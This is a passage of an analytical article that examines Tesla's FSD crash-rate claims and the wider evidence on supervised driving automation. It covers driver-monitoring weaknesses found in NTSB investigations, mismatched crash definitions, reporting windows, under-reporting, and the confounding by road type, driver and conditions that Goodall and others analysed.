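That result is worrying, but it doesn't mean that drivers miss two-thirds of dangerous errors. The participants were watching a screen, with no steering wheel to grab and no risk of injury. A driver who doesn't see trouble coming may still brake once the car starts to swerve. The researchers also chose clips in which something had gone wrong, and most of the incidents were much less serious than a major collision. They call the systems Level 3, although their description of the driver's role fits Level 2.

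Crash investigations provide better evidence of what real drivers were doing, but only in cases where supervision failed. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, describes two fatal crashes from early 2024 involving Ford's hands-free BlueCruise. In San Antonio, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car at about 75 mph and killed the stationary car's driver. In Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars at about 72 mph, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and killed both of their drivers.

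Neither the software nor the driver braked or steered before either crash. In San Antonio, a car ahead of the Ford changed lanes just in time. In Philadelphia, the car ahead swerved around the stopped vehicles but then lost control and hit the barriers. Investigators found that the San Antonio driver was distracted by the car's touchscreen system and relied too much on the automation. The Philadelphia driver was speeding, impaired by substance use, and probably using a phone.

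Ford's driver monitoring made such inattention easier. The system tracked the driver's gaze and gave an alert if the driver looked away from the road for too long, but a brief glance forward reset the timer. A driver could therefore look at the touchscreen repeatedly, glancing up only briefly each time. The system also could not distinguish between looking at the road and looking at a phone held in front of it. The NTSB called for monitoring that detects distraction better and for requirements to record crash data.

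These findings also limit what a company can learn from its own attention logs. Ford's system could log drivers as attentive while they were reading their phones. Before using such data to estimate *r*, researchers would have to check the monitoring system against what drivers were actually looking at.

Federal regulators have repeatedly questioned how Tesla keeps its drivers attentive. Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles in 2023 to improve Autopilot's safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. The agency said the system had "induced vehicle behavior that violated traffic safety laws". When such a violation occurs, the supervising driver has not intervened in time to prevent it.

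NHTSA escalated a separate FSD investigation in March 2026, concerned that the software may not detect problems or warn drivers when visibility is poor. If drivers have learned to wait for a warning, they could supervise less closely in the conditions where the software is weakest.

Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi cited an NBC News count of 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. He asked NHTSA whether it had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera obstructed, or with drivers who wear sunglasses or hats to defeat the camera.

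Cases like these prove that supervision can fail badly, but not how often it does. Videos of sleeping drivers can't show the rate, because nobody films the thousands who are awake. NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes involving driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026), but these leave out the crashes that drivers prevented. Even the failures are hard to study, because redactions limit what the public can learn from the federal records, according to Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026).

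Professional supervisors can also fail. The Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian in 2018, which Teoh and colleagues mention, had an operator behind the wheel.

### When errors become rare

Earlier research that Xiang and colleagues review supports the warning that supervision gets harder as software improves. Drivers who did not expect an accident intervened late or failed to avoid it, while those who knew they were likely to face hazards focused less on other tasks.

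Minor annoyances may keep drivers alert for longer than this suggests. Someone who has to correct a clumsy merge every 25 miles has a reason to keep watching and regularly practices taking over. But developers are trying to eliminate those annoyances too, and drivers would get no practice in a car that never needed correcting.

This could make the crash record over several years very misleading. Suppose one system improves through the three stages below while its drivers gradually stop paying attention. Other collisions remain at 0.12 per million miles, as in the earlier example.

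| Stage | Dangerous errors per million miles | Share drivers catch | Supervised collisions per million miles | Driverless collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6.00 | 99% | 0.18 | 6.12 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 90% | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Late | 0.06 | 0% | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The supervised crash rate stays the same while the driverless rate falls by a factor of 34. A critic who saw only the supervised rate could wrongly conclude that the software had stopped improving. The car's maker could have cited the same low rate at the early stage and wrongly claimed that the car was ready to drive alone.

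Attention may decline less steeply than this, but any measurement of supervision goes out of date. If researchers found at the early stage that drivers caught 99% of dangerous errors and used that figure at the middle stage, they would estimate six errors per million miles, ten times the true number. Using the middle-stage figure of 90% for the early software would give a tenth of its true error rate.

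### What a company would have to release

Supervised miles could become evidence about driverless safety if a company measured human interventions as carefully as it counts miles and published the results.

The record should include every intervention, including takeovers that the software requested, corrections that left it engaged, and actions by remote staff, along with the mileage, software version and type of road. Replaying them all would be impractical for a fleet of Tesla's size, but a random sample would be enough. In the previous section's worked example, a million interventions correspond to about 25 million miles. In a sample of that size, one or two interventions would have prevented a major collision if drivers catch half of the dangerous errors, about 14 if they catch 90%, and about 150 if they catch 99%. Data from 0.25% of Tesla's 10 billion miles could therefore help to distinguish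 these cases, which the crash rate cannot do.

The company should fix its rule for calling an intervention critical before it sees the results, and publish how the answer changes under a stricter or looser rule. It should base the rule on the collision that would probably have followed, not on how alarmed the driver was. It also needs a rule for crashes that happen just after a takeover. Teoh and colleagues counted the automation as still operating if the supervisor had disengaged it to make a last-moment avoidance maneuver. Without such a rule, a company could blame the human for a crash that the software had made almost inevitable.

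The simulation must be validated, because critical interventions are so rare that a small rate of false alarms can ruin the estimate. If the simulation wrongly showed a major collision after one harmless intervention in 10,000, a sample of a million interventions would contain about 100 false collisions, far more than the 14 real ones in the middle case. Engineers can check for false alarms by replaying stretches of road where nobody intervened and nothing happened, and for missed collisions by replaying the moments before real crashes. Outsiders should be able to test the model of how other road users react, because the result depends heavily on it.

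Before removing its supervisors, a company should publish the crash rate it expects without them, broken down by severity, for a particular software version and area, and later report the actual rate there. An accurate forecast would give outsiders a reason to trust the company's next one, for a new city or software version. Tesla had an opportunity to make such a forecast when it began removing the monitors from its Austin cars, and it will have another wherever it does the same.

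## Counting the same crashes on both sides

The Tesla crash rates in the examples so far come from the company's Vehicle Safety Report, which compares cars using FSD (Supervised) with an estimate for the average American vehicle. In the October 2026 edition, Tesla claims nine times fewer major collisions for cars using FSD, according to Motorhead. That figure is a ratio of two crash rates, so it holds only if both rates count the same kind of crash. The two rates count different kinds, and this difference probably accounts for most of the advantage Tesla reports.

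### How Tesla builds the US average

Tesla's cars report crashes automatically. They log both major collisions and minor ones, in which no airbag or other restraint fires but the impact changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. Tesla takes these definitions from federal regulations.

Tesla receives no data from most other cars on American roads, so it estimates their crash rate from government statistics. It divides the Federal Highway Administration's estimate of the miles that all vehicles travel by the number of vehicles in CISS, the federal sample of tow-away crashes. In February 2026, this gave the average of 660,000 miles per crashed vehicle. Drive Tesla Canada described the nearly 5 million crashed vehicles in that calculation as major collisions, but many were in crashes that Tesla would not count as major in its own fleet.

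Tesla is right to count vehicles here. The mileage total includes every vehicle's miles, so a crash between two cars has to count twice. Suppose 100 cars drive 10,000 miles each and have five two-car crashes among themselves. Ten cars have crashed in a million miles. A company that owned ten of those cars would expect one of them to crash in its 100,000 miles, which is also ten per million. If it compared that rate with five crashes per million miles, its average cars would look twice as dangerous as everyone else's.

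The mileage total includes freight trucks and motorcycles, but a crash enters CISS only if a passenger vehicle needed towing. The comparison therefore counts all of those vehicles' miles but not all of their crashes. This makes the average vehicle look a little safer than it is, and Tesla slightly worse by comparison.

CISS does not cover most light crashes, and it does not separate highways from other roads in the way Tesla does. Tesla fills both gaps with ratios from its own manually driven cars:

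US minor rate = US major rate × (minor collisions ÷ major collisions in manual Teslas)

US highway rate = US major rate × (highway rate ÷ overall rate in manual Teslas)

The counts in Tesla's European dossier show the effect. Between January and October 2025, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 12,668 major and about 38,600 minor collisions in North America, or 3.05 minor collisions for each major one. The November 2025 edition of Tesla's safety report put the US average at one major collision per 699,000 miles and one minor collision per 229,000 miles, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. Dividing 699,000 by 3.05 gives about 229,000, the same as the US average for minor collisions.

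Tesla therefore never measured how often the average American has a minor collision. Cars using FSD had 3.02 minor collisions for each major one, almost the same ratio as the manually driven cars, so comparing minor collisions was bound to give about the same result as comparing major ones. Tesla announced "seven times fewer" for both that month, but the second claim added almost no information to the first. The two figures differed slightly in Tesla's later *2025 Impact Report*, which put major collisions at an eighth of the US average and minor ones at a seventh, according to ifeng Tech's Chinese-language report *特斯拉发布影响力报告* (2026).

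Tesla considers its manual fleet representative because it includes more than three million vehicles across every US state and drives over 30 billion miles a year. A fleet that large makes the ratios precise, but it doesn't show that other drivers have the same ratios. For instance, automatic braking may turn some major collisions into minor ones. Cars without it would then have fewer minor collisions for each major one, and Tesla's method would overstate the average driver's minor collisions.

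Any revision of the US average changes every multiple calculated from it. The last of Tesla's older quarterly reports gave a US average of one crash per 702,000 miles, as Collision Repair Mag noted. The figure was 699,000 in November 2025 and 660,000 in February 2026. FSD's 5.3 million miles per major collision in the February edition is 8.0 times the February average but 7.6 times the November one. Motorhead reports that miles per collision have been falling in Tesla's reports, even though the headline multiple has risen to nine. A further drop in the US average could explain both trends, and so could a difference in the roads or periods that Motorhead compared.

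### Airbags and tow trucks

Suppose two cars collide at an intersection. One car's airbag fires, and the car is towed away. The other has a crumpled fender, and its owner drives it home. The US average counts both cars, because at least one passenger vehicle in the crash needed towing. If the car with the crumpled fender were a Tesla, it would not be counted as having a major collision, because none of its restraints fired. A car can also need towing without any restraint firing, for example because of a broken wheel. The human side of the comparison therefore includes many crashes that the Tesla side leaves out.

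A closer comparison was possible because the federal data also show which crashes set off airbags. Marco Benedetti, a researcher at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute and a former NHTSA statistician, used those crashes to redo the comparison for Reuters. In Tesla's figures, cars using Autopilot or FSD went ten times as far between crashes as the average driver. When Benedetti counted airbag crashes on both sides, they went about three times as far. Two other researchers checked his calculation and agreed with it, according to Carrier Management, which republished the investigation in May 2026.

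Benedetti does not conclude that FSD is three times safer, because other factors also skew the comparison, such as the newness of Tesla's cars and the roads where people use the software. Reuters showed Tesla's method to 11 traffic-safety researchers in all, and ten said the statistics amounted to misleading marketing rather than a serious investigation of safety. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

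Tesla stopped including Autopilot in November 2025 but kept comparing airbag crashes with tow-away crashes. A drop from ten to three means the mismatch had inflated the multiple by a factor of about 3.3. Only the first row of the table is Benedetti's own result. The other rows apply the same factor to Tesla's later figures, so they are only rough estimates.

| Cars | Date of Tesla's figure | Miles per major collision, as a multiple of the US average | The same, divided by 3.3 |
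|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot or FSD | Mid-2025 | 10 | 3.0 |
| FSD (Supervised) | November 2025 | 7 | 2.1 |
| FSD (Supervised) | February 2026 | 8 | 2.4 |
| FSD (Supervised) | October 2026 | 9 | 2.7 |
| Manual, with active safety features | February 2026 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Manual, older cars without those features | February 2026 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

After the correction, cars using FSD still have fewer than half as many major collisions per mile as the average vehicle, but the difference is far smaller than in the headline figure.

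The correction may go too far. By the bottom row, Tesla's oldest cars would have about 2.6 times as many airbag crashes per mile as the average American vehicle, even though Tesla considers them the best match for that average in its fleet. They had 250 major collisions, too many for chance to explain the gap. Perhaps early Teslas were unusually fast cars with unusual drivers. But Tesla may also be counting crashes that the federal airbag data miss. Its major collisions include those that fire any one-use restraint, such as a seat belt pretensioner, which tightens the belt with a small explosive charge and can fire when no airbag does. Tesla's sensors also record crashes that nobody reports to the police. If such crashes are common, dividing by 3.3 removes too much of FSD's advantage. Tesla could settle the question by publishing how many of its major collisions set off an airbag.

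Koopman noticed a related oddity in the November 2025 edition. Away from highways, the older Teslas went 776,000 miles per major collision, compared with a US average of 505,000. Koopman suggests that Tesla's customers may drive better or in less risky places, or that Tesla misses some of its crashes. The tow-away mismatch could also explain the difference, because it means the US average includes lighter crashes.

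### Tesla's defense

Tesla argues that tow-away crashes are the closest match in the public data. It considered CRSS, the broader sample of police-recorded crashes, but about 72% of its crashes in 2023 only damaged property, and most involved no airbag or other restraint. FARS covers only fatal crashes. Tesla also says it processed the data as little as possible, because any adjustment can introduce errors and bias.

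Choosing CISS over CRSS was sensible, and it made the comparison less favorable to Tesla, because CRSS includes many more crashes and would have made the average driver look even worse. Tesla could still use CISS and make Benedetti's correction by selecting the crashes in which airbags deployed, instead of counting every vehicle in CISS crashes. That would take an extra processing step, but Tesla already adjusts the national figure to estimate minor collisions and to separate highways from other roads.

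Tesla's stronger argument is the comparison with its own manually driven cars, which doesn't rely on the US average. The company presents this as its main evidence and says the national estimate "simply reinforces that conclusion". The same sensors count the same kinds of events on both sides, so the tow-away problem disappears. The July 2026 figures that IT之家 reported give a multiple of 2.5, close to the corrected national figures, although the fleet comparison has its own problems with roads and drivers. If Tesla considers the fleet comparison its best evidence, it has no good reason to emphasize the multiple of nine.

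In the letter published by Senator Markey's office, the two senators suggest that Tesla may have chosen the misleading figure intentionally. The statistics can't show whether it did, but the comparison is flawed even if the choice was unintentional.

Tesla concedes that some limitations of its data may make the US average too high and others too low. Several other counting choices affect the comparison, and not all of them favor Tesla.

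### Five seconds or thirty

Tesla's five-second window for counting a crash against FSD is much shorter than the 30 seconds in NHTSA's Standing General Order. At 60 mph, a car covers 440 feet in five seconds and half a mile in 30.

Tesla chose its five-second window to allow for the time drivers need to recognize a hazard and take over. Koopman objects that a surprised driver can take much longer than that to respond. A shorter window can only remove crashes from FSD's total, so this choice favors FSD. Those crashes presumably go into the manual total, where they make little difference. Moving 83 crashes from the manual total to FSD's would raise FSD's total of 830 in the February 2026 edition by 10%, but lower the manual total of more than 16,000 by only about half a percent.

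A 30-second window is also wrong for a crash rate, because it includes some ordinary human crashes. If a driver switches FSD off, drives for 25 seconds, then runs a red light and crashes, the order still requires a report. That makes sense for a regulator looking for defects, which would rather have too many reports than too few. But calculating a crash rate requires an estimate of how many of the crashes added by the longer window would have happened anyway.

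Suppose drivers switch the software off every 25 miles and then drive at 40 mph. Counting crashes for 30 seconds after each switch-off instead of five would add 0.28 miles each time, or about 1% of the distance driven with FSD. At the manual Teslas' rate of 0.45 major collisions per million miles, ordinary driving in those extra 25 seconds would add about 0.005 collisions per million FSD miles, which is 3% of FSD's rate of 0.18. If Tesla published a 30-second count and it was 20% higher than the five-second count, ordinary driving would explain little of the increase, unless drivers tend to switch the software off just before dangerous stretches of road.

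Federal reports offer a crude check in the meantime. Motorhead counted 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance from January to September 2026, of which 414 happened away from highways. In the first quarter, Tesla drivers were covering more than 20 million miles a day with FSD. At 20 million a day, they would drive about 5.5 billion miles in nine months, or one airbag crash per 5.7 million miles. Tesla's own figure in July was one major collision per 5.5 million miles.

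The federal reports don't show a clearly higher crash rate than Tesla's, as they should if the five-second window were leaving out many airbag crashes. This is mildly reassuring, although Motorhead alleges that Tesla's reports understate crashes. But the federal count includes Autopilot crashes, the mileage includes driving outside the United States, and both numbers come from Tesla.

### Crashes that never reach the database

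A violent crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said it never received data because the damage was too severe. According to the senators' letter, Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that poor cellular coverage and damaged communication systems may keep it from capturing some events. The police would normally record a crash this severe, so it enters the US average but not Tesla's total, which makes FSD look safer. Tesla's comparison with its own manual cars avoids this bias only if a crash is equally likely to destroy the transmitter with FSD on or off.

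Missing crashes probably have little effect on the major collision rate. Ten of them would add 1.2% to the total of 830. For deaths, the effect could be much larger, because a crash that destroys the transmitter is also more likely to kill someone.

Data can also go missing after Tesla receives them. The Benavides lawsuit concerned a Florida crash that killed a 22-year-old woman. According to Koopman, Tesla said in the case that it did not have a crash report that the car had sent. A jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla, which has appealed. In November 2025, Koopman noted that NHTSA was investigating Tesla's crash reporting and argued that any claim using Tesla's crash rates was suspect until the investigation ended.

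Tesla's safety report gives no fatality rate. According to Koopman, Tesla says this is because the car's automatic record doesn't show whether anyone died. That is true, but Tesla has to report deaths to NHTSA, and outsiders have found them there. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) counted 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. In November, Hill and Parkinson reported three more fatal crashes. These counts mix Autopilot with FSD and have no matching mileage, so they don't give a fatality rate. The record number of crashes in July may simply reflect more driving.

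It's hard to tell which way the missing fatality figures bias the comparison. Koopman suspects that Tesla would have found the resources to publish a low fatality rate if it could credibly claim one. The suspicion is fair, but the actual rate could still be low or high.

Despite this gap, Tesla estimates that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries a year in the United States. Some of the researchers who spoke to Reuters called these figures meaningless. The figures are based on the assumptions that a Tesla with FSD replaces every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that each is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces. The safety report also doesn't show that deaths fall in proportion to airbag crashes.

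### Who caused the crash

Tesla and CISS both count collisions regardless of who caused them. Koopman, who criticizes nearly everything else in the safety report, calls this good practice. It means Tesla doesn't have to decide who was at fault in crashes involving its own cars.

General Motors has claimed zero at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles with Super Cruise. Koopman, who cites the claim, points out that at-fault crashes are not the same as all crashes. Tesla similarly reported no collisions attributable to FSD's performance during its engineering drives in Europe. Neither figure is comparable to a human crash rate that includes crashes the driver didn't cause, such as being hit from behind at a red light.

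Counting every crash limits how much safer than the average driver any car can appear, because a car that gets hit sometimes can't avoid the crash. If a fifth of the average driver's crashes are unavoidable, even a perfect car on the same roads can have at most five times fewer crashes. "Nine times fewer" is possible only if the unavoidable share is 11% or less, which is a demanding condition. A multiple above the limit would suggest that the two counts cover different kinds of crashes or different driving conditions.

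### Crashes that people don't report

NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of crashes that injure someone are not reported to the police. Tesla's sensors log a collision whether or not anyone reports it. A human benchmark built from police reports therefore makes human drivers look safer than they are, which puts Tesla at a disadvantage in the comparison.

Correcting for unreported crashes means dividing the recorded number by the share that police hear about. If they hear about 40% of property-damage crashes, the true number is 2.5 times the recorded one. For injury crashes, the factor is about 1.5.

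Drivers are more likely to report a crash that needs a tow truck than a scraped bumper, so the unreported share is probably below 60% for the crashes in Tesla's benchmark. If the police missed 32% of them, the US average would fall from 660,000 to about 450,000 miles, and FSD's multiple in July 2026 would rise from about 8 to 12. On the airbag basis, it would rise from 2.5 to 3.7. Under-reporting could offset part of Benedetti's correction. To offset all of it, the police would have to miss 70% of tow-away crashes, more than NHTSA estimates for crashes that only damage property.

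The effect is much stronger when a comparison includes light crashes, as in one that made Tesla look worse than human drivers. In February 2026, Fortune compared all 14 reported Robotaxi crashes with human averages of one crash per 229,000 miles and one per 500,000 miles. Robotaxi had driven roughly 800,000 miles, so it had one crash per 57,000 miles, which looks four to nearly nine times worse.

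That comparison is as bad as Tesla's, because robotaxi companies must report minor contacts that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police. If the figure of 500,000 miles reflects police-reported crashes, and the police hear about 40% of crashes as light as these, then people crash once every 200,000 miles and the gap shrinks from nearly nine times to 3.5 times. The figure of 229,000 miles, Tesla's own estimate for minor collisions, leaves out any impact that changes the car's speed by less than 8 km/h. Robotaxi may still have crashed more often than human drivers would have, but the comparison can't show it. IIHS avoided this problem with Waymo by counting only the crashes that an ordinary driver would be expected to report.

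### How to check a crash count

Anyone comparing two crash rates can ask the same questions about the crashes on each side. If the answers differ, they can then work out which side the difference makes look safer and, if possible, by how much.

1. How severe must a crash be to count? If one side counts airbag crashes and the other counts tow-away crashes, narrow the broader count to match, as Benedetti did. If the data don't allow that, don't calculate a multiple.
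2. How recently must the software have been active? Look for results with both a short and a long window. If they differ by more than ordinary driving can explain, examine the crashes that happened just after the software switched off.
3. Who or what detects the crash? Sensors miss crashes that destroy them, the police miss crashes that nobody reports, and a company's staff may miss crashes after which the other driver simply left.
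4. Does fault matter? Count every crash on both sides, or have the same independent people judge fault on both sides by the same rule.
5. Does the total count vehicles or crashes? When the mileage covers all vehicles, a collision between two cars counts as two.

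## Matching roads, drivers and vehicles

Comparing two fleets' crash rates can be misleading if one fleet drives on safer roads, even when both count crashes in the same way. Suppose driver-assistance software has no effect on safety, and everyone crashes once per 3 million miles on highways and once per 1 million miles in cities. Drivers prefer to use the software on highways, so 80% of assisted miles are highway miles, compared with 30% of manual miles.

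| | Highway share of miles | Crashes per million miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | 80% | 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.47 | 2.1 million |
| Manual | 30% | 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.80 | 1.25 million |

The useless software seems to make driving 1.7 times safer. Even software that raised the crash rate by 50% on both kinds of road could look safe, because assisted cars would still go 1.4 million miles per crash, farther than the manual ones. Statisticians call this confounding. The groups differ in something besides the software that affects the crash rate, in this case the roads, and people mistake its effect for the software's.

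### Goodall's correction for Autopilot

In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023), the transport researcher Noah Goodall worked out how much of Autopilot's apparent safety advantage came from the roads where drivers used it. His method still applies, but his results don't describe today's FSD (Supervised), because the study covers July 2018 to March 2021, when drivers used Autopilot almost entirely on highways.

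Tesla's quarterly reports for those years gave one crash rate for cars using Autopilot and another for cars that people drove themselves with active safety features on. Averaged over the 11 quarters, the Autopilot rate was 43% lower. Tesla didn't publish the mix of roads behind either rate, so Goodall took the missing information from two other studies:

- Researchers at MIT had recorded about 323,000 miles in 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more made up 93% of the Autopilot miles but only 30% of the manual ones.
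- A national study known as SHRP 2 had put cameras and sensors in the cars of 3,500 volunteers between 2012 and 2014. It had too many young and old drivers, so Goodall reweighted it to match the ages of licensed Americans. Crashes at least serious enough to report to the police were then 2.01 times as common per mile off freeways as on them.

Goodall split each of Tesla's rates into a freeway rate and a non-freeway rate, assuming the non-freeway rate was 2.01 times the freeway rate. He then recombined them using the road mix in SHRP 2, where 28% of miles were on freeways.

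In the first quarter of 2021, for example, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. With 93% of Autopilot miles on freeways, that works out to 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 on other roads. Weighting these rates by the national road mix, 28% freeways and 72% other roads, gives 38.6. The same adjustment raises the manual rate only from 48.8 to 49.5, because manual driving was already close to the national mix. Autopilot's crash rate that quarter was 51% below the manual rate before the adjustment and 22% below it afterward.

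Over all 11 quarters, Autopilot's crash rate averaged 43% lower than the manual rate before the correction and 10% lower after it. The corrected results vary a lot by quarter: Autopilot's rate was 9% higher than the manual rate in the last quarter of 2019 but 32% lower in the first quarter of 2020.

Goodall then adjusted for age. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, fewer than 1% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed drivers, and drivers that young crashed about twice as often as average in SHRP 2. If Tesla's drivers had the same ages as American drivers, their crash rates would be about 11% higher. Goodall had no separate ages for Autopilot and manual driving, so the adjustment raises both rates by the same proportion and leaves the 10% advantage unchanged. It would matter in a comparison with the national average, but Goodall thought that comparison impossible because Tesla's threshold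 for a crash was too unclear.

### How firm the 10% is

The correction depends heavily on the ratio of 2.01, which comes from other people's cars. With the 11-quarter averages, Autopilot's advantage disappears if driving off freeways is more than about 2.3 times as dangerous as driving on them. In the November 2025 figures that Koopman examined, major collisions in Tesla's benchmark were 2.97 times as frequent off highways as on them. Tesla took that ratio from its manually driven cars. With that ratio, Autopilot would have about 19% more crashes than manual driving.

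Goodall's use of a broader category of crashes than Tesla's pushes the result the other way. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or other restraint deployed, and airbag crashes in SHRP 2 were slightly more common per mile on freeways. If that were true of Teslas, the road correction would leave Autopilot's whole advantage in place. But SHRP 2 had only about nine airbag crashes after weighting, too few to give a useful ratio, so Goodall had good reason to use the broader category.

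Other assumptions also affect Goodall's comparison. The MIT data came mostly from around Boston in early 2018, and drivers' habits may have changed later. Some roads with a 55 mph limit aren't freeways, although a study of Cadillacs with Super Cruise found a similar split between freeway and other miles. Goodall also had to assume that two cars on the same type of road face the same risk, whatever the traffic or weather. Drivers often switched Autopilot off to change lanes or leave the freeway, so its freeway miles may have been easier than the manual ones.

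The 10% is therefore a rough estimate, and the true figure could easily be zero or negative. Goodall's finding that road type can explain most of an advantage as large as 43% is more secure.

### Tesla's revised figures

In January 2023 Tesla replaced its past crash figures, saying it had found duplicate crashes, crashes in which no restraint had deployed, and invalid mileage. It also merged its separate rates for manual driving with and without active safety features into a single rate for cars not using Autopilot. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024; first preprint November 2023) examines the changes.

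The Autopilot rate fell by only 3.6% on average, but the merged manual rate was unexpectedly high. Before the revision, manual driving had averaged about 49 crashes per 100 million miles with active safety features and 70 without them. Teslas turn on automatic emergency braking by default at the start of every drive, and an earlier study of several makes found that 93% of front crash prevention systems were switched on. The merged rate should therefore have been close to 49, but it averaged 71 over the same 11 quarters.

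In eight of those quarters, the merged rate was higher than both of the rates it combined, which is impossible for a weighted average. Corrections to the data could explain that. In the quarter Goodall considered most balanced, cars would have had to travel 6.3 times as far without active safety features as with them. That multiple is uncertain because the note and the 2023 study list the original manual rates for the first two quarters of 2020 in opposite orders. With the 2023 study's order, the multiple is about 1.2, but the larger puzzle of the merged rates remains.

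Goodall suggests that Tesla may have used an unusual definition of driving with active safety features, or that some crashes may be missing from the revised data, but can't tell which. Goodall discloses paid work as an expert witness for people suing Tesla, but anyone can check the arithmetic because it uses rates that Tesla published.

For the same period, Autopilot's crash rate was 43% below the manual rate in the original figures and 62% below it in the revised ones. Goodall's road correction reduces the original gap to 10%, and applying the same correction to the revised figures would leave a gap of 40%. Without knowing which manual rate is right, we can't tell how much of Autopilot's advantage remains after correcting for road type.

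### Newer cars

The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for the average vehicle in the US, according to S&P Global Mobility data cited by Carrier Management. Many older cars lack blind-spot monitoring and automatic emergency braking, which manufacturers now include across their ranges. "Any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car," Koopman told Reuters. Tesla cites a finding that cars with automatic emergency braking have about half as many police-reported rear-end crashes as cars without it.

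Tesla's own figures show how much of its headline claim has nothing to do with FSD. In February 2026, its multiple was 8 for FSD and 3.3 for Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features. The 3.3 comes from other differences between Teslas and the average vehicle, including their age, owners and roads, and from the mismatch between airbag and tow-away crashes.

Tesla also compares FSD with early Teslas that never had active safety features, and finds 71% to 90% fewer major collisions with FSD, depending on the type of road. The early cars are about as old as the average American vehicle, so the difference also includes the effect of more than a decade of other improvements to the car.

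### FSD on against FSD off

Tesla's most useful published comparison is within its own fleet, between cars with FSD on and cars that people drive with active safety features on. It counts the same types of crashes in both groups, and it removes the difference in brand and most of the difference in safety equipment.

Comparing FSD with manual driving doesn't by itself account for differences in the roads. In North America in 2025, highways made up 63% of FSD miles but 46% of manual miles. Unlike the old Autopilot reports, Tesla's European dossier gives results for each class of road, so readers don't need a ratio from another study to adjust for road type.

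| Type of road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Fewer major collisions per mile with FSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 45% |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 11% | 10% | 69% |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 50% |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 40% |

FSD has a lower collision rate than manual driving on every class of road, so its larger share of highway miles inflates its overall advantage but doesn't fully explain it. FSD had about 0.12 major collisions per million miles on highways and 0.34 elsewhere. If FSD had the same share of highway miles as manual drivers, its overall rate would be 0.24, compared with 0.51 for manual driving. This adjustment lowers the ratio of the manual rate to the FSD rate from 2.5 to about 2.1. Autopilot's advantage shrank much more in Goodall's study.

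The two groups of cars also differ slightly. Tesla limited the FSD figures to cars with Hardware 4, its newer computer. The manual figures cover 25 billion miles in ten months, a rate that matches the 30 billion miles a year Tesla gives for its entire manually driven US fleet. They therefore almost certainly include many older cars. Tesla could remove this difference by limiting both groups to Hardware 4.

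### Who uses FSD, and when

Owners who pay for FSD may also drive differently from those who don't. Koopman suggests that they may be older, have better crash records, and live in wealthier areas with better roads. The manual figures include everyone else, such as an owner's teenage child. Drivers who have paid for the software also contribute to the manual total, but only for the miles on which they chose not to use it.

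When drivers choose to use driver assistance may matter more than who the drivers are. Research mentioned in Carrier Management found that people often avoid it in complicated traffic where it feels unsafe. Bad weather can prevent its use entirely. Koopman points to reports that Tesla's FSD switches off in sun glare, which also makes it harder for people to see. If the driver then takes over and crashes more than five seconds later, Tesla counts the crash and the dangerous stretch as manual driving, while the easier miles before the glare count toward FSD's record.

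This problem was probably worse for Autopilot, which drivers switched off for lane changes and exits that FSD can handle. Tesla counted 513 million lane changes with FSD in North America. But drivers still don't trust FSD in some situations, and those are probably riskier than the rest of the trip.

Tesla says in the dossier that its fleet figures do not control for traffic, weather, road surface, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that these factors could affect when people switch FSD on. It considers road type a meaningful stand-in for difficulty but concedes that some confounding may remain.

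Suppose half of all manual highway miles are difficult, because of rain or heavy traffic, and have three times the collision rate of easy miles. If drivers used FSD almost entirely in easy conditions, with only 5% of its miles difficult, it would have 45% fewer collisions per mile than manual driving, the reduction Tesla reports on highways, even if it had no effect on safety. If 20% of FSD miles were difficult, the reduction would be 30%.

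The 69% reduction on arterials is harder to explain this way. Even if drivers never used FSD in the difficult half of conditions, those conditions would have to be about 5.5 times as dangerous as the rest to produce that reduction. That seems like a lot for weather and traffic alone, but "arterial" covers very different roads, and the drivers and cars differ as well. Selection could plausibly explain a large part of FSD's advantage. To explain all of it on every type of road, several of these differences would have to strongly favor FSD.

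Koopman's complaint that Tesla's definition of a highway was unclear is now somewhat weaker. The dossier defines highways as limited-access roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, which excludes the rural state roads that Koopman worried about. But if those roads are counted as arterials instead, the same problem may affect the arterial figures. In one set of Pennsylvania data that Koopman cites, state highways without limited access had 6.5 times the fatality rate of the state's turnpike.

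### What the European figures add

Tesla has published the same comparison for Europe, where the product is now called Tesla Assisted Driving (European Transport Safety Council, *Q&A*, 2026). The Netherlands approved it in April 2026, and Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium soon followed. In each country, Tesla counts assisted and manual driving only from the date of approval (Thai, *Tesla Says FSD Supervised Is 5.2x Safer Than Manual Driving in EU*, 2026). This is good practice because it keeps earlier months with worse weather out of the manual total.

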